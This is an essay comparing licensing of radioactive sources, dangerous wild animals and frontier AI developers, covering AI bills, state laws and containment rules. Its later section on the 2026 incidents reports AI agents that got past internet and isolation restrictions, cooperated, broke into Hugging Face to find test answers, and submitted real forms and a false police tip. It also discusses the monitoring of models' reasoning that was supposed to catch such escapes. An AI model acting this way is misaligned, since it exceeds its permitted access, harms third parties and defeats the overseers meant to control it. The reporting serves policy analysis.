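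The NRC gave inspectors more training. GAO also wanted sellers to confirm Category 3 licences with the regulator, but this had still not happened when GAO ran another test, described in its *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). This time the investigators forged a licence instead of applying for one, sent copies to two American suppliers and bought a Category 3 quantity from each. The packages arrived in November 2021 and March 2022, and the investigators refused delivery so that the material went straight back.

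A foreign supplier did better by asking the state regulator about the licence before completing a sale, although US rules did not require this and it stood to lose the order. The regulator recognised the forgery and called the FBI.

| Test | What investigators tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Two licence applications | One granted, one withdrawn before a site visit |
| 2007 | Orders from two suppliers with an altered licence | Both agreed to sell |
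| 2016 | Three licence applications | One granted, two refused after site visits |
| 2016 | Orders from two suppliers, one with the real licence and one with an altered copy | Both were ready to deliver |
| 2022 | Purchases from two US suppliers with forged licences | Both delivered |

Across the three tests, officials granted two of five license applications, while all six approaches to American suppliers succeeded. Officials got better at screening applicants, but suppliers kept accepting paper documents at face value.

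NRC staff drafted a rule in December 2022 that would have made sellers of Category 3 material check with the regulator or use the online system. In March 2024 the commissioners announced that they were "unable to reach a decision", and the agency dropped the rule the following month, according to the Federal Register (2024). The NRC has also been working on QR codes and other features to make licences harder to forge. GAO reported that, as of March 2026, the NRC expected to finish that work in early 2027.

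The disagreement is mostly about what counts as harm. The NRC bases its security rules on deaths and injuries from radiation, and a bomb containing a Category 3 source would be unlikely to cause these quickly. GAO also counts deaths during an evacuation and the cost of cleaning up, and thinks such a bomb could cause hundreds of deaths and billions of dollars in losses. It points to a 2019 accident at the University of Washington, where about one curie of caesium, less than a Category 3 quantity, led to $156 million in cleanup and other costs.

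In a formal reply to GAO's recommendations, the NRC pointed out that a task force of 14 federal agencies and a state organisation had found no significant gaps in source security. Even if the NRC is right about the radiation, its case against the check is weak, because a telephone call costs very little and a supplier's enquiry exposed the forged licence.

### A proposal to license more people by registration

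In May 2026 the NRC proposed making some licences easier to get by creating five "standard general licences", for portable gauges, fixed gauges, analytical equipment, some medical uses and some laboratory tests. Companies would register, pay a fee and certify that they understood the rules, instead of applying individually. They would still have to keep their stocks below set limits and accept inspections comparable to those for specific licences, according to Morgan Lewis' *Material Changes* (2026).

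The case for this is that thousands of firms use the same few devices in the same way, so examining each application separately may add little. The NRC estimates net savings of about $3 million for industry, the states and itself, which is a small sum. Portable gauges are also the kind of device that the fake West Virginia company obtained a licence to buy in 2007. The risk of another such case depends largely on whether officials check that a new registrant is a real business before it can place an order. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule.

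### A British licence for a dangerous wild animal

In Britain, someone who wants to keep a leopard at home must apply to the local council for a licence under the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976. Before the Act, a private buyer needed no special permission, and in 1969 two young men bought a lion cub at Harrods, the London department store.

The applicant must be at least 18, must not be disqualified from keeping animals, and must specify the species, the number of animals and the premises. Except in unusual cases, the applicant must both own and possess the animal, so an owner cannot have a caretaker hold the licence instead. The council charges a fee and sends a vet to inspect the premises, and it must consider the vet's report before granting the licence.

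The council must be satisfied that the applicant is a suitable person and that the animal cannot escape. It also considers the animal's welfare, including its space, food, warmth, exercise and safety in a fire. Part 30 has no equivalent to these welfare considerations. The council must also refuse a licence that would be contrary to the public interest because of danger, nuisance or some other reason. This gives it more discretion than the NRC has, although applicants can appeal to a magistrates' court.

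The licence names the people who may keep the animal and the place where they must normally hold it, and it restricts when they may move it. The keeper must have insurance against any damage the animal causes. Zoos, pet shops and research laboratories are exempt because other licensing laws cover them.

A council may receive very few of these applications, and its officers may know little about dangerous animals. The vet's inspection partly makes up for this. But no national body like the NRC reviews how well each council does the job, and standards can vary a good deal between areas.

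### From state permits to a federal ban on big cats

In the United States, the rules on keeping big cats privately used to depend mainly on the state. Some states banned it, others issued permits, and a few had no state-wide permit system. From 2003, federal law restricted interstate trade in big cats as pets, but it did not stop people from keeping or breeding them within a state.

Ohio was among the states with weak rules on keeping wild animals in October 2011, when Terry Thompson opened the cages on his farm near Zanesville and then killed himself. Sheriff's deputies shot nearly 50 of his animals, including 18 tigers. Thompson had been convicted of animal cruelty and had recently left prison after a firearms case. Any proper check of his suitability would have given officials a reason to refuse him a licence. Ohio passed a law on dangerous wild animals the next year.

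The Big Cat Public Safety Act, signed in December 2022, replaced this patchwork with a national rule. It bans private individuals from possessing or breeding lions, tigers, leopards, snow leopards, clouded leopards, jaguars, cheetahs, cougars and their hybrids. Violators face up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $20,000, whereas Britain only fines people who keep a leopard without a licence.

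People who already owned big cats could keep them if they registered each animal with the US Fish and Wildlife Service by 18 June 2023. These owners may not breed the cats, acquire more or let the public touch them. Since a captive tiger can live for about 20 years, some of these animals may still be privately owned in the early 2040s.

Solove regrets this exemption, but without it Congress would have had to seize the animals, find room for them in sanctuaries, and probably pay the owners. Owners who expected to lose their animals would also have had good reason to hide them or turn them loose. At least one former British owner later claimed to have released his big cats into the countryside when the 1976 Act came in.

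The Act also lets more people stay in business than Solove's account suggests. It exempts exhibitors licensed by the US Department of Agriculture, whether or not a zoo association has accredited them. The main parks in *Tiger King* had held such licences. To keep the exemption, an exhibitor must now stop the public from touching the cats and keep visitors at least 15 feet away or behind a permanent barrier. These rules ended the business of charging visitors to hold tiger cubs, which had given parks a reason to breed more tigers than they could look after.

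### People who keep things without a licence

Evidence on unlicensed keeping of wild animals is poor because people who break the law do not report themselves. A 2001 study for the British government estimated that 85 to 95 per cent of the people who needed a licence under the Dangerous Wild Animals Act 1976 did not have one. This is only a rough guess, but even if the true figure was half as high, a large share of the animals the Act was meant to control were being kept without a licence.

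The Act has several weaknesses that help to explain this. It requires keepers to get a licence but does not require sellers to check for one. Its inspection powers apply where someone has a licence or has applied for one, so a keeper who never contacts the council is less likely to be inspected than one who obeys the law. Fees and vet's bills give owners of small animals, such as venomous snakes, another reason not to apply. There is also no national register, so counting licensed animals means asking every council.

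American officials had a similar problem with tigers. Before the ban, common estimates put the number in captivity between 5,000 and 10,000, but no agency had a reliable count. Registration under the new Act covers only owners who came forward.

Radioactive sources are easier to control than wild animals because few companies can make them and those companies need licences themselves, whereas an owner with a male and a female tiger can breed more at home. The NRC's figures are also about a different problem. GAO reports 34 cases of theft, sabotage or vandalism involving high-risk radioactive material since 1990. In one, in Arizona in 2019, a technician stole three radiography devices from his workplace, intending to release the material at a shopping mall. Police arrested him after a two-hour standoff. His employer's licence could not prevent the theft because his job gave him access to the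 devices.

### What to license, and when to ban

The regimes attach their conditions in different places:

| | Person | Place | Item | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US specific licence for a radioactive source** | Named applicant with suitable training | Locations listed in the licence | Isotope, form and maximum quantity | Purposes listed in the licence |
| **British wild-animal licence** | Suitable adult, normally the owner | Premises inspected by a vet | Species and number | No particular purpose required |
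| **Exemption for existing US big-cat owners** | Owner who registered by the deadline | No federal standard for the enclosure | Animals already owned | No breeding or public contact |

Licensing only the person is cheap, but a competent keeper can still have a weak cage. Approving only the cage does not stop its owner from opening it, as Thompson did. Limits on the item matter because someone fit to hold one small source may not be fit to hold twenty, but they are the easiest part of a licence to evade, since the holder can alter the number on it or buy from several suppliers. Restrictions on use are harder to enforce because an inspector sees the site only occasionally. They work best when a breach happens in public, as when a park lets visitors hold cubs.

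A licence makes sense when something is useful, some people can hold it safely, and officials can tell who those people are. Radioactive sources easily meet the first two conditions. The GAO tests show that officials cannot always tell who is safe, but banning the sources would take away cancer treatment and many industrial safety checks.

Unlike radioactive sources, privately owned tigers bring the public little benefit, and checking thousands of back-garden enclosures is expensive, so Congress had a good case for banning private ownership. A ban is also easier to enforce than licensing in one respect, because an officer who finds an unregistered tiger does not have to judge whether its cage is adequate. But the officer still has to find the tiger, and owners who never applied for a permit under the old rules had little reason to register under the new ones.

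## Licensing the developers of powerful AI

As of early December 2026, no American law requires a licence to train or release an AI model. Politicians, researchers and AI companies have been proposing licences since 2023, but they disagree about what the government should license. It could license the company, as the NRC licenses a hospital, or approve each model separately. It could also license only the outside experts who check the company's work.

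### The proposals of 2023

In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and should be able to revoke the licence of a company that broke safety standards.

In July, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, set out the reasoning at length. A frontier model may have dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect, its safeguards may fail after release, and copies may spread too widely to be recalled. The paper proposed safety standards, a duty to register with the government and report to it, and a means of enforcement, such as licensing.

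Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee that heard Altman, published a framework that September. The version on Blumenthal's Senate website would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing its data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could have audited applicants. Like the NRC, it would have judged the organisation as well as the product. But it would also have licensed small firms that sold facial recognition, and the main proposals of 2026 don't cover those firms.

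Congress did not pass any of this. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the federal government came to worry more about overregulation and began opposing states' attempts to regulate frontier AI.

Hawley and Blumenthal tried again with a narrower bill. It would keep advanced AI systems off the market until they met safety criteria in a Department of Energy programme, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The department would also have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight. MIRI, a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, notes in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the recommendation could include licensing or even nationalisation.

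### How the government held back models without a licensing law

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that both models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days.

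The government apparently acted because Amazon reported that someone could get round the safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the government for acting without a formal test or agreed threshold, and after customers had come to rely on the models.

OpenAI was more cautious with its next release, GPT-5.6. On 26 June it offered the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told the government who they were. The administration allowed a general release on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing in all but name.

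The description fits OpenAI's case fairly well, since the company waited for permission and then got it. But a hospital that wants a caesium source can read the NRC's tests in advance, and the NRC must grant the licence if the hospital meets them. AI developers have no such public rules. The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for frontier models in August and kept it secret. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

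An openly mandatory system would need more than an executive order. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would quickly stop the administration from imposing one without authority from Congress.

### What developers have to do in December 2026

The binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act will require much the same from 1 January 2027. New York has already opened registration for large developers, but registration only identifies them to the state and does not approve their models.

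Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. In July, the law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An audit resembles an NRC inspection more than a published document does, because an outsider examines what the company does. But none of the three states requires a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model.

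California may go further by writing baseline safety standards itself, instead of letting companies write their own frameworks as they do now. The governor's office recommended this in November, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, but it is not yet law.

In late September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president presented it as a way of working with the companies instead of regulating them.

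The dates came in December, after the companies met the Super Intelligence Force, which the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | A safety team of its own, an outside auditor, and a public timetable for technical safety controls |
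| End of January 2027 | Minimum company standards for those controls and, if possible, a compliance review by independent board members |

The companies have to hire auditors by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An AI company can release a model before its new auditor has examined anything, whereas a British council must consider a vet's report before it lets someone keep a leopard. The pledges are also voluntary, although after the export controls in June a company might hesitate to refuse the White House.

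### The federal proposals

Three bills before Congress in early December would create a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None of them would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced on 3 December, is the only one that amounts to full licensing. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and private, independent verification organisations would test the model.

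The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft also contains liability rules.

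SAFE's most unusual provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models grew in capability, or how much computation and other input went into them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which in practice would let it ban fully automated AI research.

SAFE would meet two of the main demands in a September letter to the Senate from 20 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked for binding government standards and for independent evaluators to examine models before both internal and external deployment.

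Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. It developed from a federal draft of June 2026. IAPP's *A View from DC* explained that the draft relied on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto over releases. The version introduced in July added an emergency power. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), that version also licensed the verification organisations under a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

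Under that July version, one outside body would judge whether a developer's safety framework was adequate, and an auditor would certify that the developer followed it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises this design because Congress would not have to write detailed technical standards into law. Legal scholars call this approach management-based regulation. The firm must analyse its own risks, plan for them and let someone check, but the law does not prescribe specific technical measures.

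Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make it hardest to block a model. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, examine developers periodically and report any imminent risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the department could not simply rely on the evaluators' report when asking a judge to block a model.

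Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that under the draft, the judge would weigh only the harm from blocking a model, not the harm from leaving it in use. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Even so, Hashim thought the draft handled company security and the risks of automated AI research better than the July FRONTIER Act did.

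| | Who decides | When | On what evidence | Appeal | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MONITOR Act** | Commerce regulator | Before release | Tests by independent organisations | Federal court, under general law | Approval applies at release |
| **SAFE AI Act draft** | Commerce Secretary | Before internal or external deployment, or in an emergency | Tests by government evaluators against government standards | Federal court, under general law | Covered |
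| **Revised FRONTIER Act** | Commerce regulator | When a model appears dangerous | Findings of independent organisations | Federal court, under general law | July version covered some internal incidents through reporting |
| **Anthropic's draft** | Federal judge | When a catastrophe is imminent | The Commerce Department's own case | Higher federal court | Covers "release or use" |

The entries on appeal reflect the general rule in American law that a company can ask a federal court to overturn an agency's final decision unless Congress provides otherwise. The sponsors of SAFE also promise "due process", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

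Every version therefore lets the developer go to court, but they differ in whether the model can be used in the meantime. If an agency refuses approval, the model normally stays off the market while the company sues, whereas under Anthropic's draft it normally stays in use until the government wins. A delay of a few months could cost the developer a great deal of money, but a catastrophe could happen if the model stays in use for that long.

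Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another version in September. Their bill would let the government block a model and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests.

Internal use matters because a model can do harm before its release. OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so an approval required only at release would probably not have prevented the break-in. SAFE would apply earlier, though not as early as a hospital's licence, which must be in place before the caesium arrives. The nearest equivalent for AI would be permission to begin training, which is harder to judge because there is no finished model to test.

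### How the proposals compare with a source licence

A licence for a radioactive source has several parts that work together, and AI policy has counterparts for only some of them.

| Part of a source licence | Closest AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Named responsible person** | The safety team and board committee that six companies promised | The government does not check anyone's qualifications |
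| **Permitted use** | A limited release, such as GPT-5.6's in June | It limits who uses the model more than what they use it for |
| **Inspection** | SAFE's evaluators, Illinois's audits | Inspectors have no agreed standard of safety for a model |
| **Transfer control** | Export controls on models | Sellers do not have to check that each customer has a licence |
| **Revocation** | An order to block a model | The company may still be free to build another |

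Naming a responsible person would be the easiest part to copy. A developer could appoint a safety officer with authority to stop a training run, and the regulator could check that person's experience. An internal team is also useful, but if several managers share a decision, it may be hard to find out afterwards who made it.

The permitted use stated on a source licence is harder to adapt to AI. An inspector can tell if a hospital is using its blood irradiator for something else, but a general-purpose model has no single use to check against. A regulator could still forbid certain uses, such as controlling a power station, or approve a model only for customers who had given their names. Such limits would make the model less valuable, and to enforce them the developer would have to watch its customers closely.

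SAFE comes closest to NRC inspection and in one way goes further, because its evaluators would work inside the company, while an NRC inspector visits a hospital from time to time. A caesium source changes only by decaying, but a developer can change a model in an afternoon, so more frequent contact makes sense for AI.

Transfer control has to cover both access to a model over the internet and publication of its parameters. When a customer uses a model over the internet, the developer keeps the model and can cut the customer off. This is safer than selling a radioactive source, which the buyer takes away. When a developer publishes the parameters, it cannot check everyone who downloads them or get the copies back. Theft has the same effect, and the July FRONTIER Act counted unauthorised access to the parameters as a critical safety incident.

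The NRC can revoke a hospital's authority to hold any radioactive source, whereas the blocking power in the AI bills applies mainly to a particular model. Likewise, a bipartisan bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down particular systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. If a careless developer loses one model, it still has the same managers and security when it trains the next. Altman's 2023 proposal dealt with this better, because the company itself could lose its licence.

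### Objections to licensing AI

When Altman asked for licensing, critics suspected that a leading company wanted to keep out its competitors. Lawyers, auditors and safety staff cost a new company proportionately more than an established one. Supporters reply that the recent proposals mostly cover very large developers, which already spend far more on chips than they would on compliance. This answers the objection about cost, but waiting for approval could still put new companies at a disadvantage. A company that has to wait six months to release its first model might run out of money, while an established rival can keep selling its existing models. A time limit on licensing decisions would help reduce this disadvantage.

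Companies might also gain too much influence over the people who check them. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and the evaluators would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, expects evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The July FRONTIER Act proposed licensing evaluators, so that a bad one could lose its business. SAFE would use government staff instead, but they might grow too friendly with the company they worked in, or hope for a job there.

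Others are more afraid of politicians than of the companies. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that any administration would eventually use control over AI releases as a political weapon. It would prefer that companies voluntarily give CAISI their new models a few weeks before release. In June the administration held back models without any licensing law, which supports the institute's fear but not its proposal.

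A law could limit this power with published criteria, deadlines and a right to go to court. The Center for American Progress wants similar limits, along with mandatory disclosure and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. The First Amendment might require some of these safeguards anyway. If courts treat a model or its output as protected speech, the government would have to decide quickly, by clear standards, and justify any refusal. Licensing radioactive materials such as caesium doesn't raise this speech issue. The NRC's duty to approve a qualified applicant is worth copying, although its value depends on the quality of the tests the applicant has to pass.

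Open-weight models are harder to license. Researchers and small companies value them because they can study and alter a model without depending on its developer. But approving an open-weight release is close to irreversible, because existing copies would keep working even if a regulator later found a danger and ordered the developer to stop distributing the model. A cautious regulator might therefore refuse to approve any powerful open-weight model. Supporters of licensing can reply that most open-weight models would fall below the thresholds, and that those above them need the most careful check because nobody can recall them. This reply is reasonable, but supporters who make it must accept that licensing would restrict the strongest open-weight models more than closed ones.

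Hashim and colleagues argue that SAFE's main weakness is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, or at the end of 2028 if Congress passed the bill in June 2027. Regulators need time to hire evaluators and write standards, but Congress could start some duties sooner because they need little preparation, such as giving the government access to a model before release. The July FRONTIER Act allowed 180 days for its three main sets of rules.

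Each approval would also take time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, commented on a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. It warned that the rule's strength would depend on CAISI's staff and equipment. An understaffed agency would let models through unexamined. If developers had to wait for approval, the same shortage of staff would delay safe models. Applicants for radioactive sources usually do have to wait, and that system works because they mostly want familiar devices whose design officials have already reviewed.

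There is also no agreed test of whether a frontier model is safe. This is a serious problem for MONITOR, which requires a yes or no for each model. Approval based on a poor test might do harm by persuading customers to trust a dangerous model.

Supporters can answer that a regulator can start with the company rather than the model. It can check how well the company guards its parameters, whether staff test a model before giving it access to the internet, and whether they can shut it down quickly. The NRC likewise spends much of its effort on the applicant's staff and premises. Such checks would have caught careless companies even in 2023. They would not reveal whether a careful company had built something it could not control, so they would work better as a first step.

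Finally, an American licence would have limited force abroad. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical intelligence firm Stratfor, warned in June that the administration's limits on releases could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. The government could refuse to let an unlicensed foreign model be sold in the United States, but it could hardly stop people from downloading one. Radioactive sources cross borders too, but someone has to ship them, and customs officers can look for them.

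How much this weakens the case for licensing depends on which danger is the main concern. A licence can reduce the risk that an American company will lose control of its own model, whatever China does. But licensing American developers will help keep powerful models from criminals only until they can download an equally capable one from abroad.

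## Keeping the dangerous thing contained

Anyone licensed to keep a tiger or a strong caesium source has a duty to contain it. Legislators can write that duty in three ways. They can prescribe the means, such as a fence of a certain height. They can prescribe only the result, that nothing gets out, and leave the method to the holder. Or they can require a management system, in which the holder makes a plan to prevent escapes from its own site and keeps checking that the plan works.

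### Fences, leashes and security plans

The US Department of Agriculture specifies how licensed exhibitors must contain big cats. An outdoor tiger enclosure needs a second fence around it, at least 8 feet high and 3 feet away, unless the department approves something less in writing. An inspector can check both measurements with a tape measure, but the rule only helps if someone does. On Christmas Day 2007, a tiger got out of its enclosure at San Francisco Zoo and killed a visitor. The zoo's director first said the enclosure wall was 18 feet high. It was about 12½ feet, some 4 feet below what the national zoo association recommended, and the zoo had kept big cats behind it for decades.

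Leash laws can prescribe either a method of restraint or only the result. In New York City, a dog in a public place must be on a leash no longer than six feet. Many other places instead fine any owner whose dog runs at large, so the owner can use a leash, a fence or good training, as long as it works. That flexibility suits people with different dogs and gardens, but an officer usually has nothing to enforce until the dog is loose.

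Part 37 of the NRC's regulations requires each holder of a Category 1 or 2 radioactive source to write a security plan for its site, train staff to follow it, and review the whole programme every year. Before an employee can be alone with the source, the holder must investigate the employee's background over the last seven years, have the FBI check their fingerprints against criminal records, and decide whether they are trustworthy.

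The holder must also watch the area around the source continuously and detect any unauthorised entry without delay. If someone breaks in, the holder must respond at once and call the police, and it must coordinate with them at least once a year. The holder must be able to detect an attempted removal of a Category 1 source immediately, while for a Category 2 source a weekly check that it is still there is enough.

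Part 37 does not specify how thick a door must be or which alarm to buy, because a hospital basement and a pipeline contractor's truck need different security. Some of its rules are specific, though, such as the requirement that a portable device have two independent physical barriers against removal whenever nobody is watching it.

### The case for a leash on AI

The lawyer Cary Coglianese and the computer scientist Colton Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* that regulators should take the management approach to AI. They object to "guardrails", the word politicians favour for AI rules. A guardrail on a mountain road works because the engineers know where the road goes, but they argue that AI has too many different uses for that approach to work. A film recommender, a cancer-screening tool and a self-driving car fail in different ways and for different reasons, and their developers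 keep changing them.

A fixed rule can therefore fail to prevent the harm it was written for. If a regulator bans developers from using race as a variable, a model may still discriminate by learning from postcodes, which often correlate with race, and the ban may stop the developer from checking for this. To write a better rule, the regulator would need to know more about each product than the company that built it, and regulators rarely do.

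Under management-based regulation, a firm would have to document what its system is for, how people use it, and how it might fail or hurt someone. It would then adopt procedures to reduce those risks, test the system by attacking it, monitor it after release, and revise the plan when something went wrong. Regulators or outside auditors could examine the plan and supporting records. Requirements would be stricter for more dangerous systems, just as a German shepherd needs a stronger leash than a lapdog, especially near a playground. A system with a poor safety record might need more frequent monitoring, or a regulator's approval of the firm's plan.

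Unlike a guardrail, a leash restrains a dog only while someone holds it, and human supervision of an AI system can fail in the same way. Coglianese and Crum give the example of a self-driving test car that killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona in 2018. The car's software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not work out what she was. The company had put a human in the driver's seat to take over in such cases, but she was allegedly watching television on her phone.

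Coglianese and Crum would let a regulator set fixed rules where the danger is well understood, for instance by requiring chatbots to give a crisis line number to users who ask about self-harm. But they don't think such rules could ever cover most of what AI does.

### Whether required planning works

The best-known evidence on management-based regulation comes from American factories. By the 1990s, 14 states required plants to study their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it, but generally did not require them to carry out the plans. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), the environmental economist Lori Bennear followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants over several years, comparing plants in these states with plants elsewhere. She estimated that the laws cut toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because the plants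 had made the cheap improvements first.

That is a large effect for laws that only required planning. But the states that passed them may have differed from the others in ways the comparison could not control for. The plants also reported their own releases, and a plant that fell below the reporting threshold could drop out of the figures while still polluting.

Food safety offers similar evidence. Under a system called HACCP, a producer identifies the steps at which food could become contaminated, sets limits for each step and keeps records to show that it stayed within them. A 2017 study by Travis Minor and Matt Parrett found fewer illnesses after the US Food and Drug Administration required HACCP from juice makers. However, the juice rule also prescribed a result, because it required a treatment that reduced the most relevant germ 100,000-fold. The drop in illnesses therefore can't be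 attributed to planning alone.

It is hard to know how much of this carries over to AI. Factories release chemicals every year and contaminated food makes people ill fairly often, so a company can see from the numbers that its plan is failing. An AI catastrophe would be rare or unprecedented, so a developer could follow a useless plan for years, and pass its audits, before anything exposed it.

Firms may also treat planning as paperwork. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, companies may "go through the motions". Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, the federal regulator had approved BP's plan for an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The plan listed walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, among the animals at risk, and named as an expert a scientist who had died several years earlier.

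BP had a plan, so an auditor who checked only for that would have been satisfied. A more useful audit would test the plan, as GAO did when it used fake companies to try to buy radioactive material. At an AI developer, an auditor could stage a harmless breach of the rules and see how long it took anyone to notice and stop it.

### The escapes of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using weaker safeguards than its customers get to find out what the models could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were meant to work without internet access and mostly apart from each other. They got round both restrictions, began to cooperate, and looked for the answers to their test in other organisations' systems. Within days they had broken into Hugging Face and obtained a limited amount of private data. The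 model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, the security team repaired the affected system and testing resumed. The people in charge of the repair did not know how far the agents had been working together.

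Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alert that led the company to discover its role. OpenAI made that role public two days after the alert.

Much of the blame belongs to OpenAI's supervision of the tests rather than to the technical barriers. OpenAI already had software that read the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI believes the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company now requires such monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or testing. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In June, they had let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

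In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described models that had submitted forms on real websites and worked around restrictions to finish their tasks. The company judged the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the hacking incidents it had disclosed earlier.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a police site about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Another model sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications, but the department didn't process any of them. Hoefer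 (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but found the real one when the copy failed to load.

Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

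In other cases, people had given the models internet access, either by mistake or on purpose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had connected them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately provided internet access for its own hacking test of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access as standard.

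These incidents weaken the case against fixed rules a little. AI as a whole may be too varied for them, but only a few companies and institutes test frontier models for hacking ability, and they do it in broadly similar ways. A regulator could require live monitoring of every such test, and a senior person's approval before any test connects to the internet. The monitoring rule might well have stopped OpenAI's agents, though the approval rule would not have, because the agents were not meant to be online. A regulator could add both rules to a management system, as the NRC adds weekly checks and double barriers to a holder's own security plan.

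### How soon the holder must report an escape

When something escapes, other people need to know quickly so they can protect themselves. The older regimes require a report immediately or within hours, while most of the AI laws allow days.

| Rule | What the holder must report | Deadline | Must someone be hurt first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NRC, Categories 1 and 2** | Actual or attempted theft or sabotage | Police at once, NRC within four hours | No |
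| **NRC, Category 1 in transit** | Lost or missing shipment | One hour | No |
| **Texas law on dangerous wild animals** | Escape | Immediately | No |
| **California's SB 53** | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Usually |
| **New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from 2027** | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Usually |
| **EU AI Act** | Serious incident involving one of the most powerful models | Without undue delay | Disputed |
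| **White House demand of 9 October** | Any incident involving a company's models | Immediately | No |

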